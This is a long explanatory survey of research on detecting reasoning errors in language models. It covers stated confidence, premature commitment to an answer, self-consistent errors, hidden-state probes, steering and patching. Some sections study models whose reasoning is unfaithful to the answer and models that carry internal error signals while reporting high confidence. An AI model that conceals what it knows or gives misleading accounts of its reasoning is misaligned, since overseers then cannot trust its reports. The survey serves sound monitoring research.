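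Hesitant wording in the trace is no more reliable than a stated confidence number. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B with one trained on long reasoning traces. On SuperGPQA, another model scored the decisiveness of the wording at 0.959 for the ordinary version and 0.584 for the trace-trained one. An estimate of internal confidence based on hidden states and token probabilities was nearly the same for both, at 0.911 and 0.925. The trace-trained model had picked up the self-questioning style of the traces without becoming any less sure, so phrases like "wait, maybe" will often reflect style rather than doubt.

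### Answer probabilities after a long trace

Option probabilities tracked correctness better than stated confidence in Kumaran's ordinary models, but using probabilities instead of stated confidence works badly after a long trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine reasoning models over eight rounds with messages such as "Are you sure?" and measured confidence as the probability of the words "The correct answer: X". This confidence clustered at 93 to 95%, with a correlation with correctness of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57.

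The clustering comes partly from the formula. Li and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the phrase, most of which are the same every time. If the four fixed tokens are certain and the letter has a probability of 70%, the result is 0.7 to the power of one fifth, or 93%. But if the fixed tokens are always nearly certain, including them doesn't change how the answers rank, so it can't explain the poor AUROC. Li and colleagues suggest that writing a long justification makes a model highly confident in its answer. A simpler explanation is that once a trace has reached the answer B, the next mention of the answer will almost certainly be B, however bad the argument was.

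*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825 on trivia questions for one reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.636 for the probability of the answer tokens. In models that answer immediately, the token probability has the higher AUROC.

### Committing to an answer before the reasoning

If a model's answer is nearly certain at the end of a trace, it is more informative to measure when it became so. Gai and colleagues cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they prompted the model several times for an immediate answer and recorded the share of replies that matched its answer after the full trace. In one example the share rose from 12% to 99% as the model worked out the answer. *Premature confidence* means that the share is high from the start, so the model's answer was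 apparently fixed before it wrote the reasoning.

They computed the Spearman correlation between this share and position in the trace. The correlation is 1 if agreement rises at every point and near 0 if it shows no trend. They counted traces with a correlation below 0.4 as prematurely confident. Another model, o3-mini, then split each trace into single statements and checked each one against the question and the earlier statements. The traces came from two open models with 32 billion parameters.

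| Question set | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, gradual | Traces with a flaw, premature | Traces with a flaw, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR (clues in stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

On common-sense questions (CSQA), prematurely confident traces had 2.8 times as many flaws as other traces. The ratio was only about 1.1 on GPQA and MuSR, and on MuSR it fell below 1 at some other cut-offs. Premature confidence therefore looks useful for detecting flawed reasoning on CSQA, modestly useful on LSAT, and weak on GPQA and MuSR.

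Premature confidence was also associated with flawed reasoning when the answer was correct. Among correct answers on CSQA, 10.0% of the prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the gradual ones. On GPQA, the figures were 71.4% and 56.8%. There is little other direct evidence that a confidence signal can be informative about the reasoning behind a correct answer.

The same audit shows how poorly answers and reasoning match. On MuSR, 67.2% of the correct answers had at least one flaw in the trace, while 18.7% of the wrong answers had none. (These figures can't describe exactly the same traces as the table, where neither group on MuSR has a rate as high as 67.2%.)

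The number of flaws found depends heavily on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced o3-mini, the two judges agreed on whether a CSQA trace contained any flaw in 83.8% of cases, and the gap between premature and gradual traces shrank to 9.6 percentage points (30.0% against 20.4%). On MuSR, DeepSeek-R1 found a flaw in every trace. The 67.2% figure therefore depends as much on o3-mini's standards as on the reasoning, and the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than any single rate.

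Premature confidence is also a sign of unfaithful reasoning, which can still be sound. But reasoning that doesn't affect the answer may be less sound on average, because mistakes in it don't change the answer.

Gai and colleagues also used the signal in training. At six points along each attempt, they measured the share *c* of immediate answers that were correct (no longer the share that matched the model's own final answer). They then subtracted a penalty from the attempt's score:

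penalty = η × (0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀)

The subscripts give the percentage of the trace the model had written, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If *c* rises in even steps from 0 to 1, the bracket is −0.70, so the attempt gains a bonus. If *c* is 1 throughout, the bracket is 0, so an attempt that has the right answer from the start earns less than one that works towards it.

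The largest gains were on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. On a hard version, a small model's accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 61.1%, and the share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Among correct answers, the share with a flawed trace fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. Part of the improvement in accuracy came from giving wrong attempts credit for getting close. With the penalty applied only to correct attempts, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42.

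The gains elsewhere were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on science questions rose from 71.7% to 77.5%. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the share of problems that a small model solved within 64 tries rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or two more problems out of 30. The training also seemed to make traces somewhat more likely to mention outside influence. When a competition problem came with a misleading hint, 22.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model's traces mentioned the hint, up from 15.2%.

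A program checked the final arithmetic in the Countdown traces, but a language model again judged their flaws. Training a model to show gradually rising confidence also makes that pattern weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the model might learn to produce it without reasoning well.

### The same mistake every time

Agreement among samples works well for detecting errors that vary from sample to sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that stay the same. They call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The table gives the AUROCs of three signals for separating correct answers from each kind of error on trivia questions.

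| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B, varying errors | Llama-3.1-8B, repeated errors | Qwen2.5-14B, varying errors | Qwen2.5-14B, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Self-rated truth | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, since the researchers selected only errors with no variation. The declines in the other two signals are more informative. Self-rated truth held up best of the three, so asking a model to judge its answer gives some information that asking for the answer again does not. Classifiers that read hidden states did better still, but they also lost accuracy on repeated errors.

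Tan and colleagues also counted varying and repeated errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If that pattern holds in newer models, checking for agreement will catch a shrinking share of the remaining mistakes. The trend matters more than the exact rates, because the researchers sampled with little randomness, which makes repetition more likely, and the models date from 2024.

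The errors a model repeats tend to be specific to that model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Agreement between different models is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct than one model's agreement with itself.

Researchers can also measure agreement on individual steps of a trace, which seems closer to testing the reasoning. For each step, Gani and colleagues gave the model the question and the earlier steps, had it generate ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. In one of their examples, from MuSR, a logbook belongs in the passenger cabin, but Emily moves it to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where Charles would look for it. The right answer is the cabin, where he would expect it to be.

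On a question about where Charles would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B wrote three steps, followed the logbook to the dashboard and answered wrongly. Every continuation agreed with its steps, so its confidence was 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps, separated where the logbook was from where Charles would look, and answered correctly with a confidence of 0.535. In a second example, DeepSeek-R1-8B was wrong with a confidence of 0.927, then right with 0.670 after a change of prompt made its trace longer. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. They do show how a wrong answer can get the higher confidence, because careful reasoning has many points at which the model could have said something else and a simple misreading has few.

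### Training a model to state a better number

Xi and colleagues tried to improve a model's stated confidence by basing it on a probe's score. They trained the probe to predict, from the hidden state just before an answer, whether the answer was correct. The probe was much better calibrated than the model's own statements, but most users have no access to hidden states. So the researchers sampled traces from the model, replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and trained a model on the edited traces. Training a model on its own output, edited or not, is called *self-distillation*.

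In one trace, the model incorrectly named York, rather than Glasgow, as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and stated a confidence of 85. The probe's score for York was 0.665, so the researchers changed the 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and after the answer, and left the rest of the text alone. They then used another model to discard traces in which the wording no longer matched the number.

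Training on 10,000 such traces reduced Qwen3-14B's calibration error from 0.542 to 0.113 on three question sets not used in training. Its AUROC, which would not change if every confidence score dropped by the same amount, rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The same training without the replaced numbers left the calibration error at 0.522. This is good evidence that a model can learn to state confidence that reflects more of the information in its hidden states.

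The new number mostly shows which questions the model can answer. Using the probe to pick the best of several answers to one question worked about as well as taking the most common answer, and its AUROC among answers to the same question was only 0.650. The probe learned from the correctness of short factual answers, so nothing in that training taught it or the retrained model to respond to a bad argument for a true conclusion. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores could no longer be read as probabilities.

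Confidence scores also failed to expose stable misconceptions. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions four times with the options in different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, each confidence source they tested averaged between 0.65 and 0.89, and the probe averaged 0.67.

Low confidence is therefore a reason to recheck a model's reasoning, but high confidence doesn't make checking unnecessary. If a model dividing 51 by 3 splits 51 into 30 + 24 on one run in five, repeated sampling will probably expose the slip, because most runs will give 17 and some will give 18. A model that always divides by *x* without ruling out zero will repeat the mistake on every run and may state high confidence each time. Its answer will still be correct if the zero case doesn't matter for that problem.

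## How probes detect errors from hidden states

A probe can score a single trace, so unlike repeated sampling, it doesn't rely on the model's errors varying from sample to sample. Building one requires labelled traces and access to the model's hidden states. Xi and colleagues built one to improve a model's stated confidence.

### Building a probe

The procedure in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) is about as simple as these procedures get:

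1. Have the model write step-by-step solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems, taking the most probable token each time.
2. Compare each final answer with the reference answer, and label the trace 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Record the hidden state at the last token of each trace, at several layers.
4. Rescale each number in the hidden states to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the traces.
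5. At each layer, fit a logistic regression to four fifths of the traces and score the remaining fifth. Repeat this until every trace has a score from a probe that did not train on it, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC.
6. Refit the probe at that layer on all 100 traces, and use it to score traces from new problems.

Logistic regression gives a weight to each number in the hidden state, adds up the weighted numbers and turns the total into a probability:

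P(wrong answer | h) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the weights and b is a constant. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 1 and 2 and b = 0.3, the total would be 0.5 and the probability 62%.

Real hidden states are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. With thousands of weights and only 100 traces, many choices of weights would separate the training examples perfectly by accident. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large weights:

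loss = average of −ln(probability given to the true label) + ‖w‖² ÷ 2C

‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. They set C to 0.1, and a smaller value would make the penalty stronger.

### What the design choices can distort

A probe learns whatever best predicts its labels. When labels are based on the final answer, attempts 3 and 4 at 51 ÷ 3 count as good examples. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) labels traces this way and describes correct answers with flawed reasoning as rare. The audits by Guo and colleagues and by Gai and colleagues found that such answers are common on some kinds of problem.

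The label also groups together different kinds of failure. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models. They restarted the wrong ones from many points to see whether a new continuation could still reach the right answer. Some problems were beyond the model from the start, some traces were recoverable to the end, and others became unrecoverable partway through. A probe trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, but a good overall AUROC doesn't show which failures a probe will miss. With a cutoff of 50%, this probe passed 81% of the larger model's traces that became unrecoverable partway, against 47% of those that stayed recoverable. Another probe used the same hidden states but different labels and a different training design, and it tended to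 rank these two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token's hidden state it reads. Many earlier probes used the last token of a response. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used the token where the answer itself ends, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics and from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia. This is a clear improvement for judging answers, but the hidden state at the answer may not reveal a bad inference twenty lines earlier.

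Choosing the highest-scoring of many layers inflates its score, because some layer will do well by luck. For the smallest model Yuan and colleagues tested, the AUROC fell from 0.918 in the cross-validation used to select the layer to 0.724 on 200 new problems. With samples this small, the score can also rise by chance, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.703 to 0.811. Studies disagree about where the best layers are. Orgad and colleagues favour the middle to later ones, while Piotrowski and colleagues found no clear difference among the five they compared.

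A probe's AUROC also depends on how the model's answers are sampled. Piotrowski and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same grade-school problems with different amounts of randomness in the model's answers. The AUROC was 0.742 when the model always took the most probable token and 0.910 when it sampled with heavy randomness. They suggest that errors made under heavy randomness are easier to detect. The effect of sampling alone makes it risky to compare AUROCs from different papers.

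If a study uses several traces per problem, traces of the same problem can end up in both the training and test sets, and the probe may learn to recognize the problem. Subhnil and colleagues tested this with a split in which 97.6% of test traces shared a problem with a training trace, and the AUROC rose by less than 0.01. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found a difference of at most two percentage points for a related kind of probe. Splitting by problem is an easy precaution, but these results suggest that studies that skip it still have some value.

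Splitting the training and test data by problem doesn't stop a probe from recognizing that a new problem is hard. I think this is the more serious objection to claims about early detection.

 

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a detector that knew only which group a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

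The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it had detected more than which group a problem belonged to, although problems within a group also vary in difficulty. David also stopped every trace at 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been unfinished. In Subhnil and colleagues' much larger study, removing the influence of difficulty, trace length and three other simple variables reduced the AUROC from 0.81 to between 0.72 and 0.73.

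### Errors in addition

Simple sums avoid many of these problems because each step has an exact answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 800 three-digit additions such as 652 + 185. They recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its result, and trained probes to predict the hundreds digit, where most of the model's errors occurred.

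In the later layers, the hidden states for different digits lie roughly around a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. One of the probes uses this arrangement by projecting the hidden state onto a plane and converting the angle into a digit:

digit = 10 × angle ÷ 360°

An angle of 144° gives the digit 4. Probes of this kind were about 92% accurate at predicting the digit the model was about to write. Separate probes, trained on the true sums, predicted the correct digit over 90% of the time, even though half of the model's own answers were wrong. If the two predictions differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most detectors built on this idea, and a single classifier trained directly to predict errors, were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

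The probe for the true sum might have learned to add the numbers itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues looked at an early layer, where probes could recover the individual digits of both numbers with accuracies of 88% to 100%. A probe that could add should have been able to predict the sum there too, but probes could only do so in much later layers. The researchers think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result than that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

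Detectors trained on bare sums also worked on word problems. Sun and colleagues tested them on 685 steps from grade-school problems that required only addition, and had the model write each step as an equation. The detectors were about 85% accurate without further training. One detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. When the researchers told the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected at most 21 of the 178, and with most wordings of the request it left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

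Because the labels come from the arithmetic, a detector like this could in principle flag the false claim in attempt 4 that 30 + 24 is 51, even though the final answer is right. It could not detect whether addition was the right operation.

### Intermediate answers and individual steps

Reasoning models often reach an answer, question it and try another approach, so one trace can contain several answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the traces of six open reasoning models where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. They used another model to find and grade the answer in each piece, then trained a probe to predict from the hidden state at the end of the piece whether that answer was correct. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles.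 Its scores were well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.07 respectively.

They then used the probe to stop the model early, accepting the first answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 24% fewer tokens on the mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy at a length where the probe gave 87.4%. The hidden states evidently contained information about the answers that the model didn't use to decide when to stop. However, stopping early can cut off a check of the reasoning.

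Small probes built as transformers, the type of network that language models use, can score individual steps. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) trained probes with fewer than 10 million parameters on about 32,000 mathematics traces. The probe processes the hidden states from every layer for each token in a step, averages the results over the step and outputs the probability that the step is correct. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the traces labelled the steps, given the reference answer in both cases.

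Ni and colleagues compared the probes with process reward models, language models trained to score steps from their text. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds many faulty steps with few false alarms. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of steps that are faulty, rather than 0.5. The table shows the results for steps written by Qwen3-8B.

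| Detector | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Best probe | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The reward model had 7 billion parameters, about 750 times as many as the probe. For the larger Qwen3-32B, which reasoned at length, the best reward model scored higher overall, with 0.613 to the probe's 0.585. The probe is therefore competitive and takes little compute, but it isn't clearly better, and developers have to train a new one for each model.

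Better step scores led to only modest gains when choosing among complete solutions. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 59.8% with one attempt. Using a probe to choose among five or ten attempts raised it to at most 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for the best reward model and 72.1% for a perfect selector. The probes helped more when they guided the model's choice of steps as it wrote. Accuracy then reached 76.6%, against 71.6%, on a slightly smaller group of tests.

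Step labels test soundness more directly than final answers do, but they depend on the judge. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with human marks on 95% of mathematics steps and about 90% of other steps. This agreement is good, but a label error rate of 5% to 10% still matters when most mathematics steps are correct.

### Transfer between skills

A probe would be much more useful if it recognized errors of every kind. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten sets of questions and four models, training a probe on one set and testing it on the others. They replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so a probe that got everything backwards would have had a perfect score. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but because of this scoring they are weak evidence of a general signal for truth. The model's output probabilities also usually did about as well as the probe.

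Probes detected errors better than the model's output probabilities did mainly when the training and test sets required similar skills. They transferred among sets of factual questions, and among sets that required common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

Zhang and colleagues found that probes transferred unevenly between tasks. A probe trained on competition mathematics had an AUROC of 0.83 on grade-school mathematics but 0.63 on logic puzzles, and one trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.56 on the puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles reached 0.74 on competition mathematics. The puzzles may be harder to judge, since even the probe trained on them reached only 0.67 on them.

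Ni and colleagues trained probes only on mathematics, but the probes still detected faulty steps in travel planning and science questions. This is harder to reconcile with a strict limit on transfer between tasks. These probes had more training data, used every layer and learned from individual steps, any of which might help. Variety in the training problems also seems to help. Probes trained on 2,000 varied questions scored 0.507 on average, compared with 0.461 for probes trained on 2,000 similar ones. The limit Orgad and colleagues found may therefore apply mainly to simple probes trained on one kind of short answer. A probe meant to detect invalid syllogisms would still need to be tested on syllogisms before anyone relied on it.

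### Errors the model does not report

Yuan and colleagues claim that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in the result. Their main evidence comes from Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about half of the training problems. On 200 new problems, a probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on correct ones. In 65% of the wrong traces, the model rated its confidence at 4 or higher while the probe put the chance of error above one half.

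The evidence from other models is weaker. On new problems, probes on four of them had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85, with the highest for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The highest score overall, 0.977 for a 72-billion-parameter model, comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. The paper gives no score on new problems for that model or three others.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the signal is present from the first step of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840) on 89 traces. They describe this as 98% of full-trace performance, but the full-trace score they use is 0.800 on the same 89 traces, which is lower than the 0.95 from the larger test.

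An early error signal might only show that the problem is hard. To check, the researchers sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.481 for wrong traces and 0.278 for correct ones, but only 18 problems had both kinds of trace. The difference was small in a 14-billion-parameter model (0.502 against 0.454), and in the DeepSeek model correct traces scored slightly higher than wrong ones. Some of these probes therefore seem to detect more than difficulty, but the evidence is limited.

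The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. In *steering*, they changed the hidden states along the probe's error direction as the model wrote. In *selection*, they sampled several solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. They also asked the model to retry its answers. In *activation patching*, they put hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem, either replacing the existing states or blending the two. The table shows the accuracy with and without each method.

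| Change | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, best setting | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Selection from 12 attempts, compared with a random choice | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Retrying every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Retrying only answers known to be wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Patching, full replacement | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Patching, equal blend | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
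| Subtracting the error direction on the patching problems | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

Taking the most common of the 12 answers gave 75% for both models, which was clearly better than selecting by the probe. The largest gain in the table, from 33% to 47%, may be only two more correct answers, since all the 7B patching figures match whole numbers of successes out of 15.

### Diagnostic, not causal

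Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it predicts whether the answer will be right, but changing it while holding everything else fixed would not change what the model writes. They compare the probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. A probe's accuracy can't show whether the signal it has found is causal. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that probes test for the presence of information, whether or not the model uses it.

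The four failed interventions don't settle the question either. Selection and retrying don't change the hidden states, so they can't show what those states cause. Selection's failure suggests that the probe is bad at ranking attempts at the same problem, which would happen if much of its 0.95 score came from recognizing hard problems. Xi and colleagues' probe had the same weakness. The retrying results mostly show that the model is bad at correcting its answers, since it gained only one point even when the researchers had it retry all the wrong answers and no others.

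Steering does test causation, but the formula has an odd consequence:

h′ = h − α(h·u)u

Here u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The part of the hidden state along u becomes 1 − α times its original size. Setting α to 1 removes it, but setting α to 8 multiplies it by −7, so a state that pointed away from the error direction would then point strongly towards it. The stronger settings therefore didn't push every state towards "correct", and their failure is little evidence of what such a push would do.

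Patching is also an imprecise test. Blending the states equally did more damage than replacing them completely, which suggests that the blend disrupted the model's calculations in general. Moving hidden states between runs doesn't always do this. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers put single hidden states from a reasoning trace into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states from one model and 28% from another were enough to recover the answer. This shows that a transplanted state can carry usable information, though it doesn't directly contradict Yuan and colleagues, because the experiment tested recovery of the answer rather than an error signal.

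A model may detect an error without being able to correct it. If it uses an error signal to trigger backtracking, changing that signal would affect how often it rechecks its work but might not improve its answers, so accuracy alone would be a poor test of whether the signal has this role. The experiments show only that, in two small models, changing the hidden states along this probe's direction did not reliably improve the answers.

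Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's 30 answers to each question, which raised accuracy on trivia, common-sense and mathematics questions. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions that the model did not tend to answer correctly.

Piotrowski and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by its probe score, and this beat an ordinary majority vote on all four sets of mathematics problems they tested. Choosing the single highest-scoring answer worked less well, and with many samples it fell below an ordinary vote, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. Asking the model to correct every answer reduced accuracy by 15 to 30 points, but asking only when the probe's score was low improved it on all four sets, substantially on two of them. (The best cutoff varied between sets, so a user would have to tune it first.)

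Voting and selective retrying work with any good enough predictor, so these successes don't show that the signal is causal either. They do show that the failures in Yuan and colleagues' tests are not a general limit on probes. Yuan and colleagues did not try training a model on the probe's score. That might teach the model to act on the signal, but the probe may then stop being informative.

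## Whether the information is really hidden from the reader

A probe is worth building only if methods that take less work miss the errors it finds. The statement that a model "knows more than it says" combines four claims, and each needs its own comparison. Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence for the statement as a whole.

| Claim | What the probe has to beat |
|---|---|
| The hidden states carry information about correctness | Guessing |
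| The text doesn't reveal it | The best available reader of the same question and response |
| The output probabilities don't reveal it | A classifier fitted to those probabilities |
| No other model could infer it | A probe on another model's hidden states |

Many of the probes described so far perform well above chance. Information about soundness is *concealed* if a probe can extract it from the hidden states but nobody can get it from the text or the output probabilities. Concealed information is also *privileged* if no other model could infer it.

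### Why information can only be lost

When a model must answer YES or NO, the program computes the logit margin *m* from the last hidden state, and the answer from the margin:

m = u·h

answer = YES if m > 0, otherwise NO

The margin between the two logits is u · h, where h is the hidden state and u is the difference between the weights that produce the logits. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and u were (1, 1). The states (3, 1) and (1, 3) would both give a margin of 4, so someone who saw only the margin couldn't tell them apart, but a probe with weights (1, −1) would separate them. The answer carries even less information than the margin, because margins of 4 and 0.5 both produce YES.

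Computing the margin from the hidden state, and then the answer from the margin, cannot add information about whether an argument is valid. Any rule for judging validity from the answer can also be applied to the margin by working out the answer first, and any rule for margins can be applied to the hidden state in the same way. The best possible predictor based on the hidden state is therefore at least as good as the best one based on the margin, which is at least as good as the best one based on the answer. Villuri and colleagues conclude that some concealment is to be expected in any model, so what matters is how much there is.

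A model computes its hidden states from the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Someone with that text, the model's weights and enough computing power could reproduce every hidden state exactly. The information in the hidden states is therefore never strictly missing from the text, only harder to extract, which makes "hidden" harder to define. For this reason, Villuri and colleagues define what a model knows as what a linear classifier can predict from its hidden states. Any measured gap between hidden states and text then depends on how good the reader of the text is.

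### A verdict lost at the threshold

The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to 1,200 questions about validity, even though its hidden states and logits contained information that helped distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues wrote out 30 proof structures on 20 topics each and paired every valid conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, usually a reversal such as adding "not". A probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 on proof structures that the probe hadn't trained on. The logit margin, which needed no training, had an AUROC of 0.887.

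Most of what the probe found was already in the model's output. The margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but all of them were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A threshold of zero therefore classified every conclusion as valid and was right 50.0% of the time. A threshold of about 2.93, fitted on 29 proof structures and tested on the thirtieth, raised accuracy to 81.0%. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold, and using it requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

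Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.4%, mainly because it centred the margins on zero. Letting the model reason at length gave 90.2%. A threshold can't explain that improvement, so the written reasoning probably added useful computation.

The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared in larger models from the same family (the leads below come from unrounded scores).

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
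|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's mostly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its margins still separated valid from invalid conclusions about as well as the 4B model's did. The probe's small remaining lead is not entirely negligible, since a probe correctly judged 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged.

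Anyone using the margin this way has to set a new threshold for each prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero in either direction (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margins' ranking of the conclusions changed much less. A threshold fitted to one wording worked only partly for another. With arbitrary letters in place of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking, but a few labelled examples would reveal it.

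### Validity or plausibility

The probe's score of 0.964 also overstates how well the model judged the logic. Edited conclusions are often implausible, and the content effects described earlier suggest that a model will respond to that implausibility. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusions alone, and it had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a matching probe with the premises included. When they substituted premises from a different argument, the AUROC was 0.828.

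Most of the edits were reversals, and for negated conclusions, the candidate conclusion alone gave an AUROC of 0.933. The premises mattered much more when the edit swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, where including them raised the AUROC from 0.592 to 0.915. The hidden states therefore carry information about whether the conclusion follows, but much of the headline score doesn't depend on it.

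A second task removed the plausibility cue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as 3 units left and 2 units up, and the model is asked whether the ant ends at a given position. Every wrong position was the right answer to another problem with the same number of moves, so the position alone didn't indicate whether it was correct. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

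On the maze task, Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither did much better than chance. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a lead of 0.118, which is larger than any on the logic task. The paper calls the concealed part "real but thin", which fits the logic results for the larger models, but the maze result suggests that somewhat more information can be hidden in a small model when plausibility doesn't help. The paper doesn't give a probe's score for a larger model on the maze.

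### What a good reader gets from the text

In the validity task, the model answered in one word, so a reader had nothing to inspect, whereas a written argument has visible features that can be checked. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe of the hidden states did. For the 4B model, with two other language models as strict graders, the AUROC was 0.947 for the ten features and 0.818 for the probe. Combining the features with the probe did not improve the prediction.

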